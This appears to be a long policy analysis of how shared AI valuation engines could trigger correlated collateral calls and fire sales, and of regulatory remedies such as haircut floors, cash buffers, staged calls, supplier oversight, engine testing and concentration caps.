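Supervisors are not yet collecting the missing data. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It concluded that monitoring was at an early stage. Most authorities collected some data on AI adoption, usually through voluntary surveys, but they defined AI differently. Few collected data on whether AI was making firms' market behaviour more alike or asked firms how they ranked the risk from common data and models.

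*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) seems to offer the missing evidence for American banks. Kikuchi combined the filings of 809 financial institutions with regulatory data for 2018–2025 and concluded that the banking system was becoming "algorithmically coupled". A bank counts as an adopter if its filings mention certain generative AI terms. Kikuchi estimated that an extra unit of adoption among similar banks was associated with a return on equity 0.68 percentage points higher, and 3.13 points higher among large banks.

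These estimates treat banks as connected if they are similar in size, not if they buy from the same supplier. Large banks could become more profitable together because interest rates rose or because they learned from each other, even if no two of them shared a model. Filings also cover what a bank wants investors to know about, which is not always what its staff use. The study therefore provides little evidence about shared valuations, although its definition of coupling, in which two banks become more alike the more suppliers they share, would be a good basis for collecting the right data.

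### Whether human appraisers are less alike

Appraisers valuing American home purchases often err in the same direction. *Information Losses in Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura, 2015) found that about 30% of appraisals matched the agreed price exactly and fewer than 10% came in below it. An appraiser normally knows the agreed price, and a lower appraisal can end the sale. Exact matches were more common where a slightly lower value would have made the borrower pay more for mortgage insurance. Automated valuations were more informative than appraisals about the risk of default.

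Appraisers of commercial buildings share a different bias. *How Accurate Are Commercial Real Estate Appraisals?* (Cannon and Cole, 2011) compared appraisals from 1984 to 2010 with the prices the same buildings sold for about two quarters later. The typical appraisal was off by over 12%. Across a portfolio, where high and low errors cancel, the error was still 4–5%. Appraisals lagged the market, so they were too low in booms and too high in slumps.

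The errors in these appraisals had a correlation of roughly 0.14. This estimate is the square of the portfolio error (4.5%) divided by the typical single error (12%), a method that works when there are many buildings. The correlation is far below the 0.59 for single answers from different small language models. The comparison favors appraisers, though, because they valued different buildings, while the language models answered the same questions. Two appraisers valuing the same building would probably agree more closely.

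Appraisers' valuations differ somewhat, but they share a lag behind the market. The lag makes them less accurate, so a lender may keep lending against a building that has already lost value. It also spreads markdowns over several quarters, which gives borrowers time to find cash. A valuation model that corrected the lag would give lenders more accurate values, but it would also bring more of the markdowns into the same month, even if it made no mistakes.

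### Lending that depends less on collateral

AI could also make collateral less important. *Data versus Collateral* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied more than two million Chinese firms that had borrowed from both banks and Ant Group, a technology company that lends on the basis of payments and other data. Bank lending, even without collateral, rose and fell with local house prices. Ant's lending did not once the researchers controlled for differences in demand, and it responded strongly to each firm's sales and position in the payment network.

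If more lending worked this way, a fall in property values would cut off fewer borrowers, and those without collateral would not face collateral calls. However, Ant's loans are small and short-term, so they cannot replace repo or office building loans. The data also come from one lender in a period without a severe credit crisis. A lender that sees a firm's sales fall can stop renewing its short loans within weeks, and if several lenders used the same model and payment data, they could all refuse the same firms. The risk would then shift from forced sales of collateral to a sudden loss of credit, which might lead firms to sell inventory or equipment.

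## Rules for haircuts and collateral calls

Lending based on payment data is too small to replace repo or margin loans, so the terms of secured loans still largely determine how many borrowers must sell after a markdown. Regulators can change those terms by requiring lenders to lend less against collateral from the start, limiting how fast haircuts rise, making borrowers keep cash, or giving them longer to pay. If selling starts anyway, a central bank can lend or buy assets. These measures don't correct a wrong mark, but they apply whether a faulty engine or a recession caused the markdown.

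### Ten funds with 5 more of their own money

In the earlier example, each of ten funds held assets marked at 100 and owed 80. After a 5% markdown, each had to sell 20, or 35 if its lender also raised the haircut from 20% to 25%.

If a rule fixes the haircut at 25% from the start, each fund can borrow only 75 against its 100 of assets. After the markdown the permitted loan is 71.25, so the fund owes 3.75 too much and sells 15 of assets. Over three rounds the ten funds sell a total of 194, compared with 276 at a steady 20% haircut and 423 when the haircut rises.

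If the haircut stays at 20% but each fund keeps 5 in cash, the markdown leads to a call for 4, which the fund pays from its cash. Nobody sells, so the price doesn't move and there is no second round.

In both cases the fund has financed 25 of its 100 in assets with its own money. The table shows what one fund has to sell in the first round.

| Terms | Fund's own money | Sale after a 5% markdown | Sale after a 10% markdown |
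|---|---|---|---|
| 20% haircut, no cash | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 20% haircut that rises to 25%, no cash | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| 25% haircut from the start, no cash | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| 20% haircut, 5 in cash | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| 20% haircut that rises to 25%, 5 in cash | 25 | 15 | 30 |

The fund with cash can use its extra 5 to meet the call, while the other fund's extra 5 is tied up in the higher haircut. Lenders have reason to prefer the higher haircut, because the borrower's cash may be gone by the time it defaults.

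A buffer also has to be usable. If a rule made the fund rebuild its cash immediately after paying the 4, the fund would have to sell 20 of assets, because four fifths of the proceeds would go towards the loan. It would have sold the same amount with no buffer.

### The international minimum

The Financial Stability Board's *Regulatory framework for haircuts on non-centrally cleared securities financing transactions* (2015) set minimum haircuts for securities financing, meaning repo and similar loans. According to Finadium's *FSB updates Regulatory framework for haircuts on non-centrally cleared securities financing transactions*, these floors apply to loans made to non-banks outside a clearing house against collateral other than government securities. These include loans to hedge funds against thinly traded corporate bonds, where an error in a shared valuation model could do the most damage.

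The floors are low. For corporate bonds, they run from 0.5% for bonds maturing within a year to 4% for bonds with more than ten years left. They are 1% to 7% for securitised bonds, 6% for shares in the main indices and 10% for most other assets. A seven-year corporate bond has a floor of 3%, so a borrower can hold $33 of bonds for each $1 of its own money. Under the Basel rules, a bank that lends at a haircut below the floor must hold capital as if it had no collateral, which usually makes the loan unprofitable.

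Such a floor would affect none of the ten funds. It affects borrowers with almost no haircut, for whom even a rise from 1% to 2% can mean selling half their assets. *Repo haircuts* (Grill, Hermes and Wedow, 2025) tested the floors on individual euro-area repo trades. It found that actual haircuts did not fully meet the floors, and that applying them could lower leverage, most of all at the most leveraged institutions.

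Few places have applied the floors. FSB (2019) acknowledged significant delays in some jurisdictions. By then, the FSB had moved the deadlines to January 2022 for banks lending to non-banks and January 2024 for lending between non-banks (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB updates regulatory framework for haircuts on non-centrally cleared SFTs*, 2019). It later postponed each deadline by another year (A&O Shearman, *Financial Stability Board Further Delays Implementation Deadlines for Minimum Haircut Standards*, 2020). The European Union left the floors out of its latest bank capital law and asked the EBA to report on them by January 2027. British regulators decided not to adopt them with the other Basel changes, and American regulators included them in their 2023 proposal, which never took effect.

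### Government bonds

The floors exempt government bonds, where haircuts are often zero. The Office of Financial Research's *Are Zero-Haircut Repos as Common as Advertised?* (2025) examined American repo that neither a clearing house nor a tri-party bank handles. About half of the zero-haircut trades were between companies in the same group. Excluding those, 42% of the repo outstanding had no haircut, and 65% of hedge funds' repo had none. In March 2026 the Office of Financial Research (2026) put hedge funds' net repo borrowing at more than $1.8 trillion. *Hedge Fund Treasury Exposures, Repo, and Margining* (Banegas and Monin, 2023) used a hypothetical minimum haircut of 2% on Treasury repo, which would tie up about $37 billion on borrowing of that size.

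Dealers defend zero haircuts by saying they set margin on a client's whole portfolio, where one position offsets another. Competition also seems to be part of the explanation. Hermes, Schmeling and Schrimpf found in *Unpacking repo haircuts and their implications for leverage* that the largest hedge funds get the lowest haircuts. A dealer that asks such a client for a 2% haircut may lose it to one that asks for none, which is a good reason to prefer a rule for all firms over advice to each one.

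The United States has so far relied on advice. The Treasury Market Practices Group (TMPG), a committee of market professionals sponsored by the New York Fed, recommended in May 2025 that all Treasury repo be "prudently risk managed", including through haircuts, according to its *Treasury Repurchase Agreement Risk Management Recommendation FAQs* (2025). Finadium's *NY Fed’s Nordstrom says firms should implement TMPG’s UST repo guidelines* reported that a New York Fed official asked firms to finish applying the recommendation by June 2026. *NY Fed’s push for repo haircuts gets a tepid response* reported that speakers at an industry conference were noncommittal.

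From June 2027, a stricter rule will require much Treasury repo to go through a clearing house, which charges margin on every trade. An official brief quoted by Crane Data estimates that the rule could move $1.5 trillion of uncleared bilateral repo into clearing, though most of that market will probably stay uncleared because of its open-ended loans, foreign collateral and an exemption for affiliates.

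Britain is considering both minimum haircuts and more clearing for gilt repo. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, made the case in *Gilt edged resilience* (2026). Half of bilateral gilt repo haircuts are zero. Lenders raised haircuts on pension and LDI funds during the September 2022 gilt crisis. When the Bank asked firms in an exercise how they would respond to a severe shock, many banks said they would raise haircuts on new loans, often doubling them. A higher starting haircut could make the increase smaller relative to what borrowers already post.

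Most of the 40 responses summarised in the Bank of England's *Enhancing the resilience of the gilt repo market* (2026) opposed minimum haircuts that ignored differences in risk. Respondents warned that these would raise funding costs and push funds into total return swaps, in which a bank holds the bond and passes its gains and losses to the fund. This is a serious objection, since Archegos built its positions with such swaps, but the respondents gave few numbers.

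The asset manager Insight Investment, which runs LDI portfolios and so has an interest in the outcome, estimated that pension schemes use up to £300 billion of gilt repo and that clearing or minimum haircuts could cost them billions. A 2% haircut on that amount would tie up about £6 billion of collateral. If that collateral could otherwise have earned two percentage points more, the haircut would cost £120 million a year. Clearing could cost more because it adds fees and daily cash payments.

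In November 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *BoE targets hedge fund leverage with proposed gilt repo reforms*, the Bank reported that several smaller banks charged no haircut on any gilt repo, and that some dealers gave favourable terms without safeguards such as netting across a client's trades. Dealers' net lending to the main non-bank borrowers had doubled since 2023, to £200 billion. The Bank plans to publish a roadmap in the first half of 2027.

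### Haircuts for a whole cycle

A floor limits how low haircuts go in good times, but lenders can still raise them sharply when markets turn bad. A lender sets a whole-cycle haircut from a long price history that includes at least one crisis, then keeps it roughly constant. The FSB framework recommends this approach for haircut methods in general, alongside its numerical floors.

Suppose a lender sets haircuts by the 1% value-at-risk rule described earlier. The haircut is 11.6% in calm markets, when the asset's volatility is 5%, and 34.9% in a crisis, when volatility is 15%. A fund that borrowed the maximum in calm markets would have to sell two thirds of its assets in the crisis even if the price had not moved. A steady haircut of 25% avoids that call, but in calm markets the fund can borrow only 75 against 100 of assets instead of 88.

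A long price history would also keep a faulty engine's markdown from raising the haircut, because one bad day barely changes a volatility estimate based on ten years of marks.

Clearing houses already follow a version of this idea. European rules, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, require them to use at least one of three tools. Suppose that a clearing house's model calls for a margin of 10 in a calm market and 14 in a volatile one:

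- **A buffer.** The clearing house charges at least 25% more than the model requires, so 12.5, and may use up the excess in stress. Members then have to find 1.5 instead of 4.
- **A weight on past stress.** At least a quarter of the calculation comes from stressed periods. If those imply a margin of 20, the charge rises from 12.5 to 15.5, an increase of 3.
- **A floor.** Margin can't drop below what ten years of price history would imply. If that is 11, the increase is 3.

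These tools were in force in March 2020, and initial margin still rose sharply. They reduce the size of a call but can't prevent it when volatility rises far enough. Breeden acknowledges that a less reactive model usually means higher margin in normal times.

The latest international work aims mainly to make calls easier to predict. *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025), by the three bodies that had studied the 2020 calls (BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO), makes ten proposals. They include tools that let members and clients simulate their own margin, fuller disclosure of how margin models respond to volatility, and better information from clearing members to their clients. A firm that can see in advance that doubled volatility would bring a $50 million margin call can keep that much cash ready. The proposals therefore complement cash buffers but would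 do little for a borrower with no spare cash. The three bodies expect further work, which may include amending existing standards.

### Cash buffers after the gilt crisis

The firmest rules on borrowers' reserves came after the September 2022 crisis. In 2023 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to survive a rise in gilt yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. Ireland and Luxembourg, where most of the pooled funds are based, set their minimum at 3 points in 2024.

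These buffers count a fund's own money, whether or not it is in cash. The fund in the earlier gilt example held 100 of 30-year gilts at a yield of 3.8%, with 30 of its own money. A 3-point rise in yields would cut the gilts' value to about 62, so the fund would need at least 38 of its own money to absorb the loss. With that buffer, it would have had 19.6 left when yields reached 5%, instead of 11.6. It would still have needed to turn some of that into collateral quickly, which is why British guidance also expects pension schemes to be able to top up their funds within about five days.

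The evidence that the buffers work is encouraging but incomplete. Breeden says LDI and money market funds self-insure more than they did in 2022, and gilts traded without notable disruption after the Middle East conflict broke out in 2026. That shock may not have been as severe for LDI funds as the one in 2022, so it is not a full test of the buffers.

Hedge funds used to lend more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed, but by June 2026 they were net borrowers of £85 billion, and no comparable buffer applies to them. Breeden reports that this extra borrowing could add £5 billion of gilt sales in a repeat of the Bank's stress exercise, which would more than double the original total and use up dealers' capacity to buy. The FSB's 2024 recommendations on preparing for margin calls cover hedge funds and other non-banks, as Regulation Tomorrow's *BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO publish three final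 reports on margin* explains, but they depend on national authorities to put them into effect.

A pension scheme that holds a buffer gives up the return on the shares or loans it could have bought instead. For a hedge fund that earns a fraction of a percentage point on each bond, holding 5 in cash for every 100 of bonds could make the trade not worth making.

### More time to pay

Giving funds more time to meet a collateral call is especially useful when the mark is wrong. Suppose that lenders had to collect each fund's call for 4 in four weekly instalments of 1. In the first week, each of the ten funds without cash sells 5, and their combined sales of 50 lower the price by 0.5%. If the supplier then corrects its engine, the other three instalments lapse and the funds avoid 150 of first-round sales.

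Staging the calls helps less if the markdown was right. In this example, every 100 of sales lowers the price by 1% regardless of timing, so selling slowly doesn't reduce the total price drop. In practice, buyers take time to arrive, so slower selling should help, as it did in Kohli's simulated share market.

Regulators do not generally require staged calls, and the evidence on them comes from lenders who chose to wait. Several lenders to American mortgage trusts held off in 2020. According to the Bank's summary of responses, some dealers also let clients pay late in September 2022. Respondents pointed out that a clearing house could not do the same, since a missed payment starts its default process. Moving gilt repo into clearing would therefore give up some flexibility for more reliable margin. The Bank replied that LDI funds are now better prepared.

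Large hedge funds sometimes negotiate a *margin lock-up*, under which their broker can't raise haircuts for a month or more. This protects them from the margin spiral but not from a collateral call that follows a markdown, so it wouldn't help if the valuation engine were faulty. To help in that case, a notice period would have to cover markdowns too, at least for assets with no market price.

### What the lender risks

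A lender can't tell on the first day whether a markdown is a mistake, and waiting to find out can lead to losses if the markdown is correct. Suppose a loan of 80 is backed by an asset worth 100 whose true value falls 5% a week. After five weeks the asset is worth 77.4, so a lender that had made no calls would lose 2.6 if the borrower defaulted, before any cost of selling. If the lender had made weekly calls to keep the loan at 80% of the asset's value, and the borrower had met the first four, it would be owed only 65.2. Early calls also reveal which borrowers are in trouble.

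Steady haircuts have the same weakness. If the collateral's price falls 30% before the lender can sell, a lender with a 25% haircut loses 5 on a loan of 75, whereas one that had raised its haircut to 35% would lose nothing. The industry's slow-moving margin formula for uncleared derivatives also had this weakness in March 2020.

These losses can cause a crisis of their own, because a weakened lender cuts credit to everyone. A stable haircut is therefore safe only if it is high enough from the start to cover losses in a crisis. Borrowers must then put up more of their own money even in calm markets, so fewer of them will hold the asset. Breeden notes that hedge funds have become an important source of demand for new gilts and may account for as much as 60% of trading. A haircut that drove many of them away could raise the government's borrowing costs and leave fewer buyers in the next sale.

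For shared valuation engines, the balance between notice periods and buffers depends on how soon an error would be found. If a supplier normally finds faults within days, a one-week notice period adds little risk for the lender. If errors can be detected only through unhurried sales over several months, no lender could safely wait that long, so the protection has to come from buffers.

### Central banks as a last resort

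A central bank can interrupt a fire sale by lending against the collateral, so that the borrower gets cash without selling, or by buying the asset, as the Bank of England did in 2022. It can do this after every other protection has failed, and the size and cause of the markdown don't limit how much it can lend.

The Bank's ordinary weekly facilities provide £242 billion to about 110 participants, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market* (2026). But money lent to banks may not reach the funds that face calls. The Bank's exercise found that demand for repo in a severe shock could exceed what dealers were willing and able to supply. Since 2025 the Bank has therefore had a facility to lend cash directly to insurers, pension schemes and LDI funds against gilts if severe disruption in the gilt market threatens financial stability. Many respondents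 to its consultation wanted the facility opened to more kinds of firms.

These facilities cover government bonds and other high-quality assets, but in March 2020 the Federal Reserve went further and announced that it would buy corporate bonds, with US Treasury money to absorb losses. Corporate bond yields began to fall relative to Treasury yields well before it bought any, and its holdings peaked at only about $14 billion. A credible promise to buy assets can work with little spending, but it may also encourage funds to borrow more and keep less cash, which is why the Bank wants firms to insure themselves against everything short of an extreme shock.

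A central bank that lends against collateral also has to value it. Suppose an engine wrongly cuts a bond's value from 100 to 85, and a fund owes 80 against the bond. If the central bank uses the same engine and a 20% haircut, it will lend only 68, and the fund still has to find 12. If it values the bond at 100, it can lend the full 80 and the fund need not sell. This requires a way to value the bond without the engine, and the public bears the loss if the central bank's valuation is wrong.

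## Rules for shared models and their suppliers

A central bank that can value a bond without the shared model can undo some of the damage after lenders have called for more collateral. Supervisors would rather act earlier, by making the model more accurate or by keeping its mistakes from reaching many lenders on the same day. Nearly all the rules now in force aim to make models accurate or to keep suppliers' services running. None of the rules described below requires anyone to check whether different firms' errors are correlated.

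### Guidance on a bank's own models

From 2011 American banks followed a supervisory letter, SR 11-7, which told them to test each model before using it, have independent staff challenge it, and keep monitoring it. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the letter with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps those principles but lets banks apply them more lightly to less important models. The regulators expect it to matter mostly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and say that ignoring it will not by itself bring supervisory criticism.

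The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. It therefore covers a bank's use of decision trees to value houses but not its use of a language model for the same task, although the regulators still expect the bank to have suitable controls when it uses a language model.

The regulators consider shared mistakes only within a single bank. They advise a bank to look at its models together, because common data, assumptions or methods could make several of them fail at once. They also let a bank judge a model's importance partly by the size of the portfolio that depends on it. If 40 banks each value $500 million of collateral with the same model, each could reasonably treat it as minor and do little more than monitor it, even though $20 billion of collateral depends on it in total.

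Banks should also validate models they buy, even when the supplier withholds the code or the data. One accepted method is to compare a model with other models. Close agreement between a bank's engine and a competitor's could be falsely reassuring, however, if both were trained on the same wrong prices.

### The American rule on house valuations

Six federal agencies wrote a separate rule for AVMs, which took effect on 1 October 2025. Mortgage lenders that use an AVM must have controls that aim for a high level of confidence in its estimates, protect against data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples, and comply with anti-discrimination law. Each lender decides how to meet these requirements.

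The rule covers credit decisions on a borrower's main home, including changes to the limit on a home equity line, so it would apply to a wave of frozen credit lines like the one in 2008. It does not cover rental houses or a lender's monitoring of its existing loans. It would not protect the landlords in the earlier example, whose three lenders used the same AVM.

Random testing eventually catches large shared errors. If an AVM valued every house 10% too low, with individual errors of another 10% either way, a lender that compared 200 estimates with sale prices would measure the average error to within about 1.4 percentage points. But the sales must first close and reach the public records, which can take months. Every lender using the AVM would discover the error at about the same time, after acting on the estimates.

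### Critical suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets financial supervisors oversee technology suppliers directly. Their first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. Most were cloud, software and telecoms companies, but the list also included Bloomberg and the data business of the London Stock Exchange Group, which both sell bond prices. In Britain, similar rules have been in force since January 2025 for suppliers that the Treasury designates.

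Both regimes aim to keep services running and data secure. They suit an accident like the SunGard failure of 2015, when funds had no values for days, much better than a wrong valuation. If a hacker corrupted a price feed, the supplier would probably have to report it as an incident, but a model delivered on time with an unintentional error would probably meet the standard.

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) notes that the authorities responsible for the stability of the EU financial system as a whole can't regulate AI developers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU.

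### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy as high-risk. Their developers will have to meet standards for data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2027.

A model that values a bond or an office building does not assess a person, so it generally falls outside the Act's high-risk category. This is unfortunate in one respect, because the Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, in which a system's past outputs distort its later inputs. An automated valuation model that learns from forced sales caused by its own markdowns is in such a loop.

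### The FSB's 12 practices

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) set out 12 voluntary practices for financial firms in a consultation that opened on 10 June 2026. Four cover firm-wide governance and eight cover the handling of each AI system. The FSB published the final version on 15 October, adding material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

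The consultation report repeats the FSB's 2024 warning that common models and data could make firms behave alike. It also lists collateral management among the areas where firms already use AI, though it gives no figures and does not mention valuation specifically.

The remedies are narrower. Each firm or group must manage its own concentration by recording which suppliers it depends on and planning how to leave them. An exit plan works well if a supplier goes bankrupt, but it helps less with a wrong valuation, because the lender has to know the valuation is wrong before it can switch. If many lenders then switched to the same fallback on the same day, they would all revalue their collateral together.

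Suppliers sometimes change the model underneath a product without adequate notice, and going back to the old version can be hard or impossible. Some large banks therefore update their contracts to require notice of changes. In one of the FSB's worked examples, a lender keeps its old non-AI model running beside the new one and compares the results. After a bad update, that lender would see one of its two collateral marks drop while the other stayed the same.

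Advance notice of a model update could backfire by letting outsiders sell before a markdown, as traders sold ahead of portfolio insurers in 1987. A supplier could avoid much of this by sending the update to a few lenders at a time without announcing its effect on particular assets. But until all lenders had updated, they would value the same bond differently, and borrowers would move to those still using the old version.

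The practices depend on information from suppliers, such as technical summaries and audit certificates. Large suppliers can produce these more easily than small ones, so a firm that followed the advice carefully might end up with a more popular supplier. GFMA (2026), an industry association for banks and other financial firms, asked the FSB not to let the practices and examples become prescriptive requirements, and the final version remains non-binding, so firms are free to ignore it. The FSB also did not design the practices for risks from the most advanced AI models, as Orrick (2026), a law firm, noted, although some of the practices would help.

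### What the European committee proposed

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. They matched 11 existing features of AI with five sources of systemic risk, such as leverage and common exposures. Model uniformity contributes to four of the five.

In experiments, people who see an algorithm err abandon it more quickly than they abandon a person who errs. A lender may therefore react abruptly to news that its model is broken, so exposing a faulty model during a crisis could itself lead lenders to pull back. Supervisors who plan to expose faults need a replacement valuation ready.

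They conclude, with qualifications, that existing tools can handle the risks. They suggest recalibrating capital and liquidity requirements, strengthening circuit breakers (rules that pause trading), adapting central bank lending, and giving supervisors more staff and computing power. These measures would help regardless of what caused a markdown. Customers would learn from their proposed labels on financial products that a firm used AI, but not whether its competitors used the same system.

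Their idea that AI suppliers should have "skin in the game", meaning that they bear part of the risk, targets the shared model itself. It would need a law or contract that made suppliers pay for wrong valuations, and evidence of what the asset was worth, which is hardest to find for assets that seldom trade. It could also make valuations worse. A lender that loses money because collateral was overvalued has an obvious claim, while a borrower who sold because of an undervaluation has no contract with the supplier. A supplier that paid only for overvaluations would lower its estimates, and all its customers would share the bias. To prevent this, suppliers would have to be liable for undervaluations too.

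### Giving every engine the same collateral

Supervisors already run banks' risk models on identical test portfolios. They could test valuation engines similarly by having each lender value the same set of, say, 1,000 thinly traded bonds and rental buildings every month. They would need the valuations, the date and version of each engine, and any later sale prices. A bank supervisor could run this for banks, but including other lenders would require new powers.

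The correlation between two engines' errors can miss a mistake they share. If both mark every office building 10% too low, apart from small unrelated differences, their errors have a correlation of about zero across the buildings, because correlation measures only how each error departs from the engine's own average. Simulated markets suggest that a mistake that is the same for every asset is the dangerous kind, because it doesn't cancel out. Supervisors would therefore have to report the average error for each type of asset and count how many loans would get a mistaken call.

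They can also send the portfolio twice, which avoids having to know what the assets are worth. The second copy would contain a planted fault, such as a batch of foreclosure auctions recorded as ordinary sales. The buildings are the same in both copies, so any difference between an engine's two marks is an error caused by the fault. If six of ten engines cut their marks by 8% and four by 1%, the six share a weakness, even if they come from different suppliers.

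This works only for faults that somebody thinks of, and suppliers that use their own data would have to plant the fault in a test copy of the engine. Suppliers could also tune their products to a portfolio they had seen before, so supervisors would need to keep the assets secret and change them often. Supervisors would also do better to tell each lender only how accurate its own marks were, since a lender that saw everybody's marks would be tempted to move its own towards the middle.

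### Reporting who depends on what

Counting suppliers can understate how much lenders depend on the same source. If three engines value the collateral for 40%, 30% and 30% of the lending in a market, two dollars of lending picked at random have a 34% chance of depending on the same engine. If the two smaller engines run on one foundation model, the chance of depending on the same underlying model is 52%. If all three engines learned from the same sales records, the chance of depending on the same data is 100%.

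A useful report would cover the valuation engine, the model beneath it and the data, and give the value of loans that allow a collateral call within days. In Europe, the Digital Operational Resilience Act already makes firms keep a register of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors. American banks commonly keep inventories of their models. Neither record shows which valuation is used for which collateral call. The FSB has also urged authorities to monitor firms' reliance on a small number of suppliers (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB issues fourth AI report*, 2025).

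Reporting would cost less than the other proposals, but the reports would be weak evidence by themselves, since supplier concentration did not predict crashes in Kohli's simulations. Supervisors would mainly use them to decide whom to include in a test. A published list of the most widely used engines would interest attackers, and lenders might treat inclusion as an official endorsement. If one of the engines turned out to be faulty, the list could also lead lenders to lend less.

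### Stress tests that assume a wrong mark

Most stress tests assume that prices really fall. A test for shared error would assume that one engine marks down a class of assets whose value has not changed, and that the supplier takes days to notice.

The earlier example of ten funds shows what such a test could reveal, assuming the haircut stays at 20% and the funds have no cash. Six of the funds have lenders whose engine wrongly cuts its marks by 5%. Those six funds sell 120 in total to meet margin calls, which lowers the market price by 1.2%. The other four funds then receive margin calls too, and total sales reach 174 over three rounds.

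In this example, the total still reaches 142 if the supplier corrects the engine after the first round. The six funds are safe again, but the four whose marks were never wrong have to sell because the price has now actually fallen. If the lenders compare the mark with a second source before making any calls, and accept the correction, nobody sells.

The Bank of England could add a scenario like this to its exercise on how firms would respond to a severe shock. It would need to know which lenders use the engine, how much cash their borrowers have, and how quickly the contracts let the lenders call. The FSB also suggests that firms explore joint scenario tests with AI suppliers. Only the suppliers can say how long a correction would take.

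The answers would be reliable only if firms predicted their own behavior accurately. A lender may tell its supervisor that it would pause and check before making a margin call, but make the call immediately when its competitors are selling. Repeating one scenario every year would also lead all firms to prepare for the same fault.

### Requiring different models

The most direct remedy is to stop too many lenders from using the same engine. A supervisor could do this by capping each engine's share of lending, using the data used for concentration reporting.

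This example has ten lenders, and an engine's typical error is 6%. As before, a lender makes a mistaken call if its mark is at least 10% too low, and the errors of different engines have a correlation of 0.48.

| Engines in use | Average number of mistaken calls | Chance that five or more lenders call together | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten lenders use the best engine | 0.5 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
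| Four, three and three lenders use three equally good engines | 0.5 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| The same split, but the two smaller engines run on one model and make identical errors | 0.5 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| The same split, but the two smaller engines have typical errors of 10% | 1.1 | 7.9% | 1.5% |
| Five lenders use the best engine and five use one with typical errors of 10% | 1.0 | 18% | 2.4% |

If the alternative engines are as good as the shared one, diversity halves the chance that five or more lenders make a mistaken call on the same day. If they are worse, the cap forces six lenders onto poorer engines and makes such days more common than if everyone had used the same engine. The three-engine split makes these days less common only if the two smaller engines' typical errors stay a little under 8%.

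The third row shows how a market can meet a rule only on paper. Three suppliers share the market, but two of them built their products on the same foundation model, so six lenders still err together. To notice this, a supervisor would have to check which foundation model each product uses, and even different foundation models may make similar mistakes. A 50% cap also can't reduce the chance that five of ten lenders call together, because half the market still uses one engine.

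The chance that all ten lenders make mistaken calls at once is lower in every row below the first. If a crisis happens only when nearly all lenders act together, a cap could be worth some loss of accuracy. But for collateral, nobody has measured how many lenders must act together to cause a crisis. A cap would also protect weak suppliers from competition, and the lenders forced to stop using the best engine would probably be the small ones that adopted it last.

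A second valuation of each asset looks more promising. If every lender used two engines with 6% errors, even the same two, and made a margin call only when both marks were at least 10% too low, each would make a mistaken call 1.1% of the time, compared with 4.8% using one engine. After a real fall of 20%, it would still make the call about 92% of the time instead of 95%.

A cautious bank or examiner might reverse this rule and act on the lower of the two marks, which would raise mistaken calls to 8.5%. The rule also has no effect if both engines run on the same model and make the same errors, and it delays calls when a real fall in value is small. Lenders could apply it only to assets with no market price, where a second valuation is most useful.

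### Whether capital can cover the risk

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, doubt that financial cushions can deal with the risk from shared AI models. The two Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity, model many AI agents built on one foundation model. Ordinary risks shrink when pooled across a group, but a fault in the shared model hits every agent. They prove that the average loss per agent in the worst cases has a floor that adding agents cannot lower. They argue that AI agents' risk has no equivalent of bank capital, and that the only way to lower the floor is to limit dependence on any single foundation model beforehand.

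An example shows why the floor matters. Suppose each of 100 lenders has a 1% chance of losing 10 in a given year. If their losses are unrelated, a shared reserve of 50 is enough in more than 99.9% of years. If one engine causes all the losses, the lenders lose 1,000 together in one year out of 100, so sharing a reserve saves them nothing and each needs its own 10.

Each lender could hold that 10 in capital. Capital is meant for rare losses and covers them whether or not they are correlated, provided that supervisors set the requirement high enough. Cecchetti and colleagues also include capital among their proposals. It works well when a valuation engine overvalues collateral for years, as the mortgage ratings did, because the loss then falls on the lenders.

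More capital for the lender is a poor answer to a mistaken markdown. When a fund sells bonds at a low price to meet a margin call, the lender is repaid in full, so its capital is never used. The fund and the other holders of the bond take the loss, and their own cash protects them. More capital for the lender helps only indirectly, by letting it wait. In the earlier example, the lender that waited five weeks while its collateral lost value would have lost about 3% of its loan. A lender with enough capital to absorb that loss could question a mark before acting on it, though nothing would oblige it to.

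Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim is that checking and correcting can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible. They assume that no review can happen before the irreversible act, which here is the sale. That fits a crypto exchange whose software sells collateral within seconds, but a fund with a day to answer a margin call still has time to challenge the mark, and the lender can withdraw the call. Nagaraj and Lee also describe their numbers as illustrative and leave fitting them to real data as an open problem. Their theory is a good reason to keep a person or a second engine between the mark and the sale. It is a weaker reason for a cap on foundation models, and such a cap would face all the problems in the table.

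### What supervisors are doing now

Supervisors have recently focused mainly on cyberattacks and AI agents. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk was the most immediate concern about the most advanced models (FSB, 2026). He also warned that growing leverage could amplify a market correction, but he did not link this to shared models.

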